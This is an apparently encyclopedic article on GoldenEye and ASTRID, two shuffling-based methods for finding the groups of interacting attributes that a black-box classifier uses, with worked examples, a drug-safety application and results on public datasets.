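# GoldenEye and ASTRID: finding the attribute interactions that a black-box classifier uses

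## Black-box classifiers and permutation tests before 2014

GoldenEye and ASTRID are methods for finding which columns of a data table a classifier uses together to make predictions. Both shuffle columns in a controlled way and measure how the predictions change. Andreas Henelius, Kai Puolamäki, Henrik Boström, Lars Asker and Panagiotis Papapetrou, data-mining researchers in Finland and Sweden, published GoldenEye in 2014. *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2016) introduced ASTRID, which uses the same kind of shuffling in a statistical test.

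A classifier is a program that assigns each row of a data table to a class. For example, a row might describe a patient, with columns for body temperature and gender, and the classes might be "ill" and "healthy". A learning algorithm usually builds the classifier from training rows whose class is already known. The columns the classifier uses to predict the class are its attributes (also called "features" or "variables"). Its accuracy is the share of separate test rows that it classifies correctly.

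A person can read a small decision tree, but not a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary in a space of many dimensions, is almost as hard to understand. In practice, analysts treat such models as black boxes. They can choose the inputs and observe the outputs, but do not inspect what happens in between. Model-agnostic methods work with any classifier because they use only its inputs and outputs, or treat the training procedure as a unit that takes in a table and returns a classifier.

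### Why a score for each attribute is not enough

Papapetrou (2019), in *Model interpretability and deep learning*, illustrated the problem with a table of sixteen rows and four binary attributes, A to D. Every combination of A, B and C occurs in two rows, so the table fits into eight lines:

| A | B | C | D (in the two rows) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | both 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | one 0, one 1 | 1 |
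| 0 | 0 | 1 | one 0, one 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | one 0, one 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | one 0, one 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | both 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | one 0, one 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | one 0, one 1 | 0 |

The classes of all sixteen rows follow one rule, which assigns class 1 when A differs from B or when C is 1. A classifier that follows this rule ignores D. It can use C on its own, since every row with C = 1 belongs to class 1. A is useless without B, because six of the eight rows with A = 1 belong to class 1, and so do six of the eight rows with A = 0. The same holds for B without A. An analyst who can read the rule can see all this directly, but with a black box, the analyst has to recover it by feeding the classifier altered data.

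Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced with random forests in 2001, is the best-known way to measure how much a classifier depends on an attribute. The analyst shuffles that attribute's values across all rows, leaves the other columns unchanged, and records how much accuracy falls. A large fall means the classifier depends on the attribute.

When A is shuffled, the prediction stays at 1 in the eight rows with C = 1. In each of the other eight rows, the shuffled value differs from the old one half the time, and the prediction flips when it does. The classifier therefore gets four of the sixteen rows wrong on average, so A scores 0.25. By symmetry, B also scores 0.25. When C is shuffled, the prediction stays the same in the eight rows where A and B differ and flips half the time in the other eight, which again gives 0.25. D scores 0. Permutation importance thus correctly discards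 D but gives the other three attributes identical scores, even though C can make the prediction 1 by itself and neither A nor B can.

The missing information is a grouping, which divides all the attributes into non-overlapping groups and puts attributes that the classifier uses together in the same group. Papapetrou's grouping for this table is {A, B}, {C}, {D}. A group with one member, such as {C}, is called a singleton.

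### Shuffling within classes

Shuffling a column across the whole table destroys both the attribute's relation to the class and its relation to the other attributes. To study the second relation separately, an analyst can use within-class permutation, which shuffles a column only among rows of the same class. Each class keeps the same values in every column, and only the way those values combine into rows changes.

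Its effect is easiest to see with the exclusive-or function, the part of Papapetrou's rule that concerns A and B. The two binary attributes take all four combinations, and the class is 1 when they differ. The table below shows the original rows, one possible result of shuffling the two columns separately within each class, and one possible result of shuffling them together, so that each A value stays with its B value. The predictions come from a fixed classifier that applies the exclusive-or rule.

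| True class | Original A, B | Shuffled separately | Prediction | Shuffled together | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1, 1 | 0 (right) |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 (wrong) | 0, 0 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 (right) | 1, 0 | 1 (right) |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 (right) | 0, 1 | 1 (right) |

In class 0, column A holds one 0 and one 1, and so does column B. A random shuffle of two values either swaps them or leaves them in place, with equal probability. If both columns swap, or neither does, the rows are still (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the predictions don't change. If only one column swaps, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both predictions flip. Each case has probability 1/2, and the same is true for class 1, so the expected fidelity (the share of rows whose predicted class stays the same) is 1/2. Joint shuffling only moves intact pairs between rows of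 the same class, so fidelity is always 1.

The contents of each column within each class are the same before and after, so the whole loss comes from breaking the pairs. *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2017) also defines an interaction this way: attributes interact when they are dependent once the class is known. Other researchers use the word for a non-additive effect in a model's function, which is a different property.

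Papapetrou's table fits this definition slightly less well than the exclusive-or does. Among the twelve rows of class 1, C is 0 only where A and B differ, so C is not strictly independent of A and B. Shuffling C separately within each class changes one prediction in twelve on average, whereas separating A from the other columns changes one in four. Grouping attributes in real data will often involve a similar judgement about how much loss to tolerate.

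### The two tests of Ojala and Garriga

Within-class permutation entered the study of classifiers as a significance test. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, examined two ways of checking whether a classifier's low error reflects something real in the data, and both follow the same procedure. The analyst trains a classifier on the original table and estimates its error by cross-validation, that is, by repeatedly training on one part of the rows and testing on the rest. The analyst then makes *k* shuffled copies of the table, trains the same kind of classifier afresh on each copy, and estimates the error again. If *b* of the shuffled copies give an error as low as the original or lower, the p-value is

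*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*k* + 1).

The added 1 counts the original table among the possible outcomes, so *p* is never zero. With 99 shuffled copies, the smallest possible value is 0.01. A small *p* means that such a low error would be unusual if the null hypothesis were true. The analyst determines the null hypothesis about the data by choosing what to shuffle.

Test 1 shuffles the class labels and leaves the attributes unchanged. Its null hypothesis is that attributes and class are independent, P(X, C) = P(X) P(C), where X stands for the attributes and C for the class. Researchers had used this test for years, especially in computational biology. Golland and Fischl (2003), for example, applied permutation tests to classifiers that separate two groups of medical scans. Such data have very many measurements and few training examples, so a good-looking result can easily arise by chance. Ojala and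 Garriga found that Test 1 gives low p-values even when the class structure in the data is weak. Passing it therefore shows little more than that the result is not pure chance, and the classifier may still predict badly.

Test 2 leaves the labels alone and shuffles every attribute separately within each class. The null hypothesis is that the attributes are independent of one another once the class is known:

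P(X | C) = P(x₁ | C) × P(x₂ | C) × … × P(xₘ | C).

The naïve Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each attribute separately, makes this assumption. If a classifier does as well when trained on the shuffled tables as on the original, it gained nothing from dependencies between attributes. If it does clearly worse, it was using some of them. In experiments on real and synthetic data, Ojala and Garriga found that the test clearly showed whether a classifier used such dependencies.

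If a classifier that can learn the exclusive-or rule is trained on many copies of the example's four rows, its error on the original table is close to zero. After label shuffling, the error is about 1/2, so Test 1 gives a small p-value. Within-class shuffling makes the two classes look alike, because zeros and ones are equally common in each column and the columns are no longer related. The error is again about 1/2, so Test 2 also gives a small p-value. If A and B are instead each an independent, noisy copy of the class, Test 1 still gives a small p-value but Test 2 gives a large one, because shuffling the columns separately within each class removes nothing that the classifier needs.

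High accuracy alone does not show that a classifier combines attributes. In 2017, Henelius and colleagues ran Test 2 as a check on ASTRID. A support vector machine with 84% accuracy on a soybean dataset got a p-value of 0.26, while the same kind of classifier got 0.00, to two decimals, on a dataset of vehicles.

A large p-value in Test 2 can mean either that the data contain no dependencies within classes or that the classifier cannot use them. For example, naïve Bayes trained on the exclusive-or table has an error of about 1/2 both before and after shuffling, so the p-value in Test 2 is large even though A determines B within each class. A different classifier may give a different result on the same data.

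Test 2 also breaks all the links between attributes in the same shuffle, so a small p-value does not show which links the classifier uses. Four attributes can be grouped in fifteen ways, and a small p-value is evidence against only one of them, the grouping in which every attribute stands alone. On a larger version of Papapetrou's table, the test would detect an interaction, but it would also do so if the classifier had paired A with C or had needed all four attributes at once. With ten attributes, there are 115,975 possible groupings. Henelius and colleagues pointed out in the first ASTRID paper that Test 2 covers only the case in which every attribute stands alone, and that the same permutation argument is valid for any grouping, provided that the columns of each group move together. GoldenEye and ASTRID both start from that wider family of shuffles.

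### Where the authors came from

Puolamäki had worked on randomization for some years before GoldenEye, in a Helsinki research community that treated it as a general tool for judging data mining results. Ojala (2011), in *Randomization Algorithms for Assessing the Significance of Data Mining Results*, illustrated the reasoning with invented grocery prices from ten shops. The prices of milk and bread have a correlation of 0.93, but this could be because some shops charge more for everything. A fair comparison would randomize the prices while keeping each shop's general price level, and then check whether the original correlation is unusually high compared with those in the randomized data.

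*Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues, including Puolamäki, 2009) turned this reasoning into a procedure for analysing data in several rounds. The randomization preserves whatever earlier rounds have established, so a later result counts as new only if it remains unusual against tables that share the earlier findings. The paper's worked example is a table of zeros and ones with nine rows and eight columns. When the randomization preserved only the row and column totals, six sets of columns contained ones together significantly often, with p-values from 0.003 to 0.044. When it also preserved the frequencies of the two smallest sets, which were pairs, none of the four larger sets remained significant. Preserving the two pairs also raised the p-value for a division of the rows into two clusters from 0.011 to 0.096, so finding the clusters after the pairs added little.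 Within-class permutation follows the same principle, with each attribute's relation to the class as the known result.

Henelius joined this line of work at the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health. *Explaining Interval Sequences by Randomization* (Henelius, Korpela and Puolamäki, 2013) applied constrained shuffling to the gaps between successive events. The events were heartbeats from 54 people with normal rhythm and 29 with heart failure, and occurrences of selected words in *Pride and Prejudice*. Shuffling the order of the gaps accounted for nearly all the measured features of the word sequences, but not for a pattern over time in the occurrences of the name "William". It left well over half of the heartbeat features unexplained. According to the paper, no null model is universally appropriate and there are no clear guidelines for which properties to preserve; the choice depends on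 the research question.

These researchers were closely connected. Puolamäki and Garriga had written *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009), on the problem of testing many patterns at once, with Sami Hanhijärvi. Ojala's thesis contains the 2009 paper on iterative data mining and the 2010 paper on classifiers. In the preface, Ojala thanks Puolamäki and Garriga and names Papapetrou as a colleague. Papapetrou later became a professor at Stockholm University, where Boström and Asker worked on a practical medical problem.

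That problem was the side effects of drugs. Stockholm University's *Research proposal submitted to SSF encompassing 19 MSEK* (2011) records that Boström, Asker and Hercules Dalianis applied to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research in April 2011 for 19 million kronor over five years. They proposed to detect adverse drug reactions from sources that included electronic patient records and registries of prescribed drugs. The foundation funded the project from 2012 to 2017, and the grant paid for part of Boström's and Asker's work on GoldenEye. The project's main goal, according to Boström's *Final report*, was to develop techniques and software for analysing very large and varied collections of data in support of drug development and patient monitoring. Two drugs that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination, so a list that scores each drug by itself may not show which ones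 a doctor should keep apart.

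## GoldenEye, 2014–2015: attributes that a trained classifier uses together

GoldenEye analyzes a trained classifier without changing it. It feeds the classifier shuffled versions of a data table and searches for the finest grouping of attributes that keeps most predictions the same. Attributes that can't be separated without changing too many predictions stay in the same group.

### One permutation for each column

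The shuffle extends within-class permutation to any grouping. Henelius and colleagues wrote it out formally in 2016 and called it the GoldenEye permutation. Let X be a table with n rows and m columns, and let C(i) be the class of row i. For each column j, the procedure draws a permutation πⱼ of the row numbers and fills the shuffled table X′ by the rule

X′(i, j) = X(πⱼ(i), j).

Row i thus receives, in column j, the value that stood in row πⱼ(i). The permutations must meet two conditions:

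- C(πⱼ(i)) = C(i) for every row and column, so a value can move only to a row of the same class.
- πⱼ and πₖ are identical whenever columns j and k belong to the same group, so the columns of a group move as a block.

All permutations that meet these conditions are equally likely. If one group contains every column, whole rows are shuffled within their class, and every combination of values is preserved. If each column is its own group, the result is the shuffle in Test 2 of Ojala and Garriga. Papapetrou's sixteen-row table has twelve rows in class 1 and four in class 0, so each group can be permuted in 12! × 4! ways, or about 11.5 billion. With so many possible permutations, in practice the method draws a random sample.

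Published descriptions differ on what "class" means here. The 2016 definition uses the class labels in the dataset. *Controversy Rules* (Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy, 2018), a paper on regions of data where classifiers disagree, describes GoldenEye as shuffling values "within a predicted label", meaning among rows that the classifier assigns to the same class. The formal definition allows both, since an analyst can use the classifier's predictions as C. In Papapetrou's example, the classifier gets every row right, so the two versions are the same.

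Shuffling within the true class and shuffling within the predicted class give different results when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it is right on 80% of the rows in each of two classes. Shuffling whole rows within the true class keeps every combination of values intact, but a position keeps its prediction only if the classifier is right on both the old row and the new one, or wrong on both. The probability of that is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Shuffling whole rows within the predicted class replaces each row with another that has the same prediction, so no prediction changes and the comparison starts from a perfect score. That makes the predicted class the more natural choice for a method that describes a classifier, mistakes included, and the calculations below use it.

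### Fidelity and the search for groups

GoldenEye scores a grouping by its fidelity, which is the average share of rows for which the classifier f gives X′(i) and X(i) the same class, whether or not that class is correct.

Papapetrou defines the task as finding the grouping with the highest fidelity for a chosen number of groups. Trying every grouping is feasible only for small tables, so GoldenEye searches greedily. It starts with all the attributes in one group and moves them out one at a time, each into a group of its own. A threshold Δ limits how far fidelity may fall.

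Papapetrou's slides trace the search on the four-attribute table, where the classifier predicts 1 if A differs from B or if C is 1. The threshold is 0.75.

| Stage | Grouping | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {A, B, C, D} | 1 |
| First removal | {A, B, C}, {D} | 1 |
| | {A, B, D}, {C} | 0.92 |
| | {B, C, D}, {A} | 0.75 |
| | {A, C, D}, {B} | 0.75 |
| Second removal | {A, B}, {C}, {D} | 0.92 |
| | {A, C}, {B}, {D} | 0.75 |
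| | {B, C}, {A}, {D} | 0.75 |
| Third removal | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 0.75 |

The search removes D first because doing so doesn't lower fidelity. It removes C next because separating C lowers fidelity less than separating A or B would. Only splitting A from B remains, and that would lower fidelity to the threshold, so the search stops and outputs {A, B}. It then turns to C and D, with A and B now permuted separately. Fidelity is 0.75 whether C and D are permuted together or separately, so each becomes a singleton.

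In this example, Δ equals the fidelity of the grouping in which every attribute is on its own. A set of attributes therefore counts as a group only if keeping it together preserves more predictions than separating all the attributes. The analyst chooses Δ, and a different value could change which sets count as groups.

The last step removes attributes that the classifier does not need. A singleton may be an attribute that the classifier uses on its own, like C, or one that it ignores, like D. Within-class shuffling cannot distinguish the two because it preserves each attribute's relation to the class. GoldenEye therefore shuffles each singleton across the whole table. Shuffling D does not change fidelity, so GoldenEye removes it. Shuffling C lowers fidelity from 0.92 to 0.75, by the same calculation as before, so C stays. The final output is {A, B}, {C}.

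According to Papapetrou, the running time grows with the square of the number of attributes and, because of sampling, does not depend on the number of rows. For ten attributes, the first pass examines at most 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 splits, a tiny fraction of the possible groupings.

The greedy search can miss the best grouping. Papapetrou says that it can find the optimum if fidelity is monotone, which means that breaking up a group never raises it. This condition can fail. Suppose that the rows of one predicted class are copies of (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), in equal numbers, and that the prediction changes only if the first attribute differs from both of the others. Separating the first attribute alone makes it differ from both half the time, so fidelity in that class is 1/2. If all three columns move separately, it differs from both only a quarter of the time, and fidelity rises to 3/4. In the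 same table, pairing the first attribute with either of the others preserves every prediction, so the search has to choose between two equally good groupings. Henelius and colleagues later called the GoldenEye search a heuristic.

### What the experiments covered

The five authors tested GoldenEye on two synthetic datasets and 26 real ones from the UCI repository, a public collection that machine-learning researchers use for comparisons. They used classifiers trained with 15 common learning algorithms, and released their implementation as a package for the statistical language R.

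GoldenEye found groups of interacting attributes that the different classifiers used. It then compared the groupings of different classifiers on a single dataset to find similarities that accuracy alone cannot show. It also compared how far each learning algorithm generally exploits interactions across all the datasets.

The synthetic data are the main test of correctness, because their makers know which attributes belong together, whereas the correct grouping for a real dataset is unknown. High fidelity on real data shows that a grouping preserves the predictions, but the search selects groupings for that property, so high fidelity is weak evidence that the groups mean anything to a doctor or an engineer.

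### GoldenEye++ and adverse drug events

In 2015 the same authors published a revised version, GoldenEye++, with Isak Karlsson and Jing Zhao, two doctoral students whom Boström and Asker co-supervised. GoldenEye++ replaces fidelity with a more sensitive measure. Papapetrou explains that fidelity can be too crude, for example when one class is much larger than the other.

This was a practical difficulty because adverse drug events are rare in patient records. Suppose a classifier flags ten patients out of 1,000. If separating two drugs in the table made all ten warnings disappear, fidelity would still be 0.99, and the two drugs would count as independent under any ordinary threshold. Fidelity also misses changes in estimated risk that don't change the predicted label. If the classifier issues a warning only above 50%, a patient whose estimated risk drops from 45% to 5% counts as unchanged.

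Many classifiers compute a probability for each class before they choose a label. GoldenEye++ can use the correlation between these probabilities for the original data and for the shuffled data, so it can detect a change even when every label stays the same. If the comparison goes row by row, the correlation can fall below 1 even when all the columns are shuffled together, because each row then holds a different patient with a different risk. A grouping's correlation is therefore better compared with those of other groupings than with a perfect score.

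Papapetrou presents groupings for nine adverse drug events. The datasets for drug-induced headache, anaphylactic shock, angioneurotic oedema (a swelling beneath the skin) and allergy gave only trivial groupings. In the usual mathematical sense, a trivial grouping puts each attribute in its own group or all of them in one group, and neither would point to a particular combination of drugs.

Henelius and colleagues later suggested using attribute groups to search for drug combinations that can cause adverse reactions. Even a clear group of two drugs would only be a reason to investigate them, because it would mean that the classifier's output depends on how the drugs occur together in the records. Doctors might prescribe both for the same severe illness, and the illness could be responsible for the reaction.

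### Lost fidelity from an additive rule

GoldenEye may group attributes even when the classifier scores each one separately, as naïve Bayes does, so a group does not necessarily mean that the classifier combines its members in some special way. Papapetrou points out that a naïve Bayes classifier with two binary attributes can benefit from correlation between them, and concludes that knowing a classifier's parameters is not enough to know how it uses the data.

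This illustrative example does not come from the GoldenEye experiments. The fixed rule "predict 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1" labels the four rows (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Naïve Bayes, trained on these labelled rows, learns the same rule.

The row (0, 0) is alone in predicted class 0, so shuffling cannot change it. The other three rows belong to predicted class 1. Among them, x₁ and x₂ are each 0 once. When the two columns are shuffled separately, the two zeros land in the same row with probability 1/3.

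| Position of the two zeros | Probability | Rows of predicted class 1 after shuffling | Fidelity over all four rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different rows | 2/3 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 |
| Same row | 1/3 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) | 3/4 |

The expected fidelity is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 11/12, or about 0.92. Moving the columns together would give 1.

The loss arises because selecting rows by their predicted class makes x₁ and x₂ dependent. In the full table, x₁ carries no information about x₂, but among the rows with prediction 1, any row with x₁ = 0 must have x₂ = 1, since otherwise the prediction would have been 0. In that sense the two attributes interact, although each still contributes to the score separately. They interact only through the cut-off at 1. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the label when x₁ is 0 but not when x₁ is 1.

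This distinction matters for drug safety. Let x₁ and x₂ be two drugs, either of which can trigger a warning on its own. Neither drug alters the other's effect in the score, and a pharmacologist would not call this an interaction. GoldenEye could still group them, depending on Δ. With the threshold of 0.75 from Papapetrou's example, a fidelity of 11/12 is high enough for x₁ and x₂ to become singletons, as C did with the same score. If the analyst sets Δ to the fidelity of the all-singleton grouping, which is 11/12 here, the two attributes form a group.

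The size of the loss in fidelity also does not show whether A is useless without B. If the table consisted almost entirely of (0, 1) and (1, 0) in equal numbers, shuffling A and B separately would turn about a quarter of the rows into (0, 0), and fidelity would be about 0.75. Separating A from B lowers fidelity just as much in Papapetrou's table, where A is useless without B.

GoldenEye can also miss attributes that a classifier uses together. Suppose a rule predicts 1 only if both attributes are 1, and the table contains only the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). All rows within a class are then identical, so shuffling has no effect and fidelity stays at 1. GoldenEye would report no group, although the rule requires both attributes.

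These problems come from keeping the classifier fixed. Henelius and colleagues found that ASTRID, which retrains the classifier on shuffled data, typically accepts any grouping of attributes when the classifier is naïve Bayes.

### Combinations that the classifier never saw

In the additive example, every shuffled row also occurs in the original table, but real tables lack some combinations of values. If a table of patients has columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling them separately among the healthy patients can produce a pregnant man. The classifier will still return a prediction for this row. A decision tree, for instance, sends every possible row to one of its end points. But no training row of that kind influenced the prediction, so a change in the prediction after shuffling may reflect little more than how the learning algorithm happened to treat combinations it was never trained on.

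GoldenEye can give different groupings to two classifiers that make the same prediction on every real row. For example, a large table might have attributes A and B that are always equal and are 1 in half the rows, and an attribute C that is 1 in half the rows, independently of A and B. One classifier predicts 1 when C is 1, and the other predicts 1 only when C is 1 and A equals B. Their predictions are identical on any data from the same source. When GoldenEye shuffles A and B separately within each predicted class, the first classifier keeps a fidelity of 1. The second changes its prediction for half of the rows in class 1, so its fidelity falls to 0.75. GoldenEye would discard A and B for the first classifier and group them for the second.

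The first classifier is also a counterexample to the claim on Papapetrou's slides that an attribute is independent of the others if shuffling it within classes leaves performance unchanged. The classifier's performance does not change under this shuffling, although A and B are identical in every row. As with a large p-value in Test 2, the lack of change may mean only that the classifier does not use the link between the attributes.

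The group {A, B} correctly describes the second classifier's function. It would matter a great deal if the classifier were later given rows where A and B differ, perhaps because a sensor had broken or a hospital had changed its forms. But it explains none of the predictions that the classifier has made so far. Henelius and colleagues accept this consequence when they write that GoldenEye reveals the structure of a classifier function, including structure that comes from overlearning (fitting accidental patterns in the training data).

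When the data has only a few binary attributes, an analyst can check how many shuffled rows match a combination in the training table and discount the losses from rows that don't. With dozens of attributes, or with continuous measurements such as blood pressure, nearly every shuffled row is new. The analyst then has to judge which combinations are plausible, which requires subject knowledge that the classifier and the shuffle don't provide.

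## ASTRID, 2016–2017: testing groupings by retraining the classifier

ASTRID (Automatic STRucture IDentification) shuffles the training rows within each true class, trains a new classifier on them, and measures its accuracy on separate, unshuffled test rows. If this classifier is as accurate as one trained on the original rows, the shuffle destroyed nothing that the learning algorithm needed.

GoldenEye describes one trained classifier, including any accidental patterns it picked up in training. Henelius and colleagues designed ASTRID to find which attributes depend on each other in the data, in a way that this kind of classifier can learn. The earlier example of two attributes that are always equal shows the difference. GoldenEye grouped them for one classifier and discarded them for another, although both classifiers made the same prediction on every real row. Like GoldenEye, ASTRID produces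 rows in which the two attributes differ, but it uses them only for training. It measures accuracy on real rows, where the class depends on the third attribute alone. If the learning algorithm picks up that rule, accuracy doesn't drop, and the two attributes become singletons.

Impossible rows, such as the pregnant man, can still distort what the algorithm learns. ASTRID also requires the training data and the learning algorithm, whereas GoldenEye requires only a table and a working classifier. Because ASTRID trains thousands of new classifiers, its result does not describe any particular classifier that a hospital or bank already uses.

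### The hypothesis and its p-value

Each grouping corresponds to a claim about how the attributes X are distributed within each class C:

P(X | C) = ∏ P(X_S | C), with one factor for each group S.

For four attributes with the grouping {a₁, a₂}, {a₃}, {a₄}, this becomes

P(X | C) = P(a₁, a₂ | C) × P(a₃ | C) × P(a₄ | C).

Within a class, a₁ and a₂ may depend on each other in any way, but they carry no information about a₃ or a₄. If every attribute is in its own group, the formula is the null hypothesis of Test 2.

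ASTRID's null hypothesis is that the data come from a distribution of this form. If so, every table that the GoldenEye permutation can produce is as probable as the original one, and the original should look like a typical member of that set. The p-value has the same form as in Test 2:

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*R* + 1).

Here *R* is the number of shuffled copies of the training table, and *b* is how many of them yield a classifier at least as accurate on the intact test rows as one trained on the original table.

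Henelius and colleagues used at least 250 copies and rejected a grouping when *p* was below 0.05. With 250 copies, *p* is below 0.05 when at most 11 of the retrained classifiers match the original accuracy.

In the 2017 paper, written for a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning, Henelius and colleagues replaced the p-value with a confidence interval. The interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the accuracies on 250 shuffled copies. A grouping passes if the upper end is at least as high as the original accuracy, which is nearly the same cut-off as before.

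### The search

A single group containing every attribute always fits the data, so among the groupings that pass the test, ASTRID searches for the one with the most groups. This grouping has no unnecessary links between attributes, and its smaller groups are easier to interpret.

The search has three stages:

1. As in GoldenEye, the algorithm detaches attributes one at a time from a single large group. At each step it tries every remaining attribute and detaches the one that leaves the highest average accuracy over 100 shuffled training tables. It continues until every attribute is on its own, which gives an ordered list.
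2. The algorithm cuts the ordered list into two blocks at every possible point. For each cut, it shuffles the two blocks separately and records the average accuracy.
3. To make *k* groups, it cuts the list at the *k* − 1 points with the highest scores. It does this for every *k* from 2 up to the number of attributes, tests each grouping, and keeps the one with the largest *k* that passes.

The guide to the R package, *ASTRID*, uses a dataset whose correct grouping is {a₁, a₂}, {a₃}, {a₄}. A support vector machine (SVM) gives the order a₃, a₄, a₂, a₁. The best cut is after a₃, and the next best is after a₄. Both keep a₁ and a₂ together, so accuracy is still 0.89 with two groups and 0.88 with three. The only remaining cut separates a₂ from a₁ and lowers accuracy to 0.73, with a p-value of 0.00. The search therefore returns the grouping with three groups.

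Henelius and colleagues proved that the search finds the best grouping for a given *k* if average accuracy is monotonic, meaning that breaking up a group in the best grouping always lowers it. Formally, let 𝒮₀ be the best grouping, and let F(𝒮) be the set of groups in 𝒮₀ that remain whole under a grouping 𝒮. Average accuracy T̂ is monotonic if T̂(𝒮) < T̂(𝒮′) whenever F(𝒮) is a proper subset of F(𝒮′).

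The proof follows the order in which ASTRID detaches attributes. True singletons come first because detaching them breaks no group. The next attribute detached must break a group. The rest of that group can then be detached without further loss, whereas breaking another group would lower accuracy again, so each group's members are adjacent in the list. A cut between two groups breaks neither and scores higher than a cut through a group, so the *k* − 1 best cuts are the correct boundaries.

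Real accuracies do not always meet this condition. In the March 2017 revision of their first paper, Henelius and colleagues write that it should intuitively hold in many real situations, and in the workshop paper they assume only that it holds approximately. Their results on a diabetes dataset are a clear exception, because a random forest's accuracy rose from 0.70 with the original training data to an average of 0.72 after shuffling had separated all eight attributes. The theorem therefore explains why the search is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee the result on a real table.

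The search is much faster than trying every grouping, but retraining still makes it slow. With 36 attributes, the first stage takes 36 + 35 + … + 1 = 666 evaluations and the second takes 35, for a total of 701. Each evaluation trains 100 classifiers, so the search trains 70,100. Testing the 35 resulting groupings on at least 250 copies each adds at least 8,750 more. In the 2016 version of the paper, a run on a dataset of this size took 186 minutes with an SVM and 201 minutes with a random forest. The workshop paper gives about 42 minutes for each. Run time depends on the learning algorithm as well as the number of attributes. The slowest run in the 2016 version took 226 minutes, using a random forest on a dataset of vowels with only 13 attributes but 11 classes.

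### A dataset with a known answer

The four-attribute dataset has two classes of 500 rows each. In one class, a₁ and a₂ rise and fall together, and in the other, one rises as the other falls. Each has the same distribution in both classes, so neither is any use alone. Attribute a₃ carries some information about the class, and a₄ is noise. The 2016 version reports these results:

| Groups | SVM: accuracy, *p* | Random forest: accuracy, *p* | Naïve Bayes: accuracy, *p* |
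|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89, 0.72 | 0.91, 0.82 | 0.73, 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.78 | 0.91, 0.83 | 0.73, 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.74, 0.00 | 0.74, 0.00 | 0.73, 1.00 |

ASTRID finds the correct grouping for the SVM and the random forest. For naïve Bayes, it accepts even the all-singleton grouping, because that classifier never used the link between a₁ and a₂.

All three classifiers reach about the accuracy that a₃ alone can provide. In the package's example, a₃ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.6 in one class and −0.6 in the other. Classifying rows by the sign of a₃ gives the right class for about 73% of them.

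This is an easy test because the dependence between a₁ and a₂ is strong, there are only fifteen possible groupings, and separating the two attributes lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points. It shows that the method works when the signal is large, but gives little evidence about whether it can find weak interactions among dozens of attributes.

### Public datasets

Henelius and colleagues then used datasets from the UCI repository, nine in the 2016 paper and ten in the workshop paper's results. They chose datasets on which the SVM and the random forest predicted reasonably well at default settings. They used half of each dataset's rows for training, a quarter as test data for the search, and a quarter for the significance tests.

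The credit-a dataset has 653 credit applications and 15 attributes with code names such as A10. In the 2016 version, the SVM's accuracy was 0.87 on the original data. The search returned ten groups with a p-value of 0.10, while eleven groups gave a p-value of 0.04, just below the threshold. One of the ten groups held A4, A5, A10 and A11, another held A2, A3 and A9, and the other eight attributes were singletons. With a random forest, the search split the attributes into 15 singletons, so an analyst using only that classifier would report no interactions.

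The authors also used the ten groups to anonymize the training data. Over 100 repetitions, shuffling left an average of 0 of the 327 distinct original rows intact, and an SVM trained on the shuffled data still had an average accuracy of 0.85. However, counting intact rows is a narrow measure of privacy, because the columns of a group move together. Each applicant's values for A4, A5, A10 and A11 stay together, and that combination could be enough to identify someone.

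Researchers could use the same reasoning to shorten surveys. If the grouping is correct, different people can answer different groups of questions, and a researcher can combine answers from people in the same class into complete training rows. Henelius and colleagues proposed this for credit data but did not run such a survey.

The workshop paper applies ASTRID to the vote dataset, which records the positions of 232 US politicians on 16 issues. The classifier predicts whether each politician is a Republican or a Democrat. With an SVM, ASTRID returned one group of nine issues and seven singletons. The group contained crime, handicapped infants, religious groups in schools, the right to sue under the Superfund law on toxic waste, the budget resolution, the MX missile, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, and aid to El Salvador. The singletons included immigration, education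 spending, and a freeze on physicians' fees.

Henelius and colleagues describe the group as roughly military and foreign policy plus economic and social issues, and the singletons as mostly domestic economic and export issues. Those descriptions are broad enough to fit many other groupings, and economic issues appear in both. The evidence for this exact division is also thin. The SVM trained on the original data classified 54 of 58 test rows (a quarter of the 232) correctly, an accuracy of 0.931, which was also the upper end of the interval. With the same interval, one more correct prediction by that SVM would have made the grouping fail.

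Such ties are common because the search keeps the finest grouping that passes. In 11 of the workshop paper's 20 results on public data, the original accuracy equals the upper end of the interval to three decimal places.

As a check, the authors compared ASTRID with Test 2 of Ojala and Garriga. Test 2 did not detect the SVM using interactions on the diabetes or soybean data, or the random forest using them on diabetes or credit-a. ASTRID returned only singletons in exactly these cases. The agreement shows that the software behaves consistently, but it is not independent support for the method, because ASTRID returns only singletons when the all-singleton grouping passes, and testing that grouping is the same as running Test 2.

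The workshop paper says the classifiers appear to use few interactions in many of the datasets. The results for diabetes and soybean fit that description, but the SVM kept 16 of 18 attributes in one group on the segment data and 11 of 13 on the vowel data. An analyst can learn very little about which interactions matter from a group that contains nearly all the attributes.

### When shuffling improves the classifier

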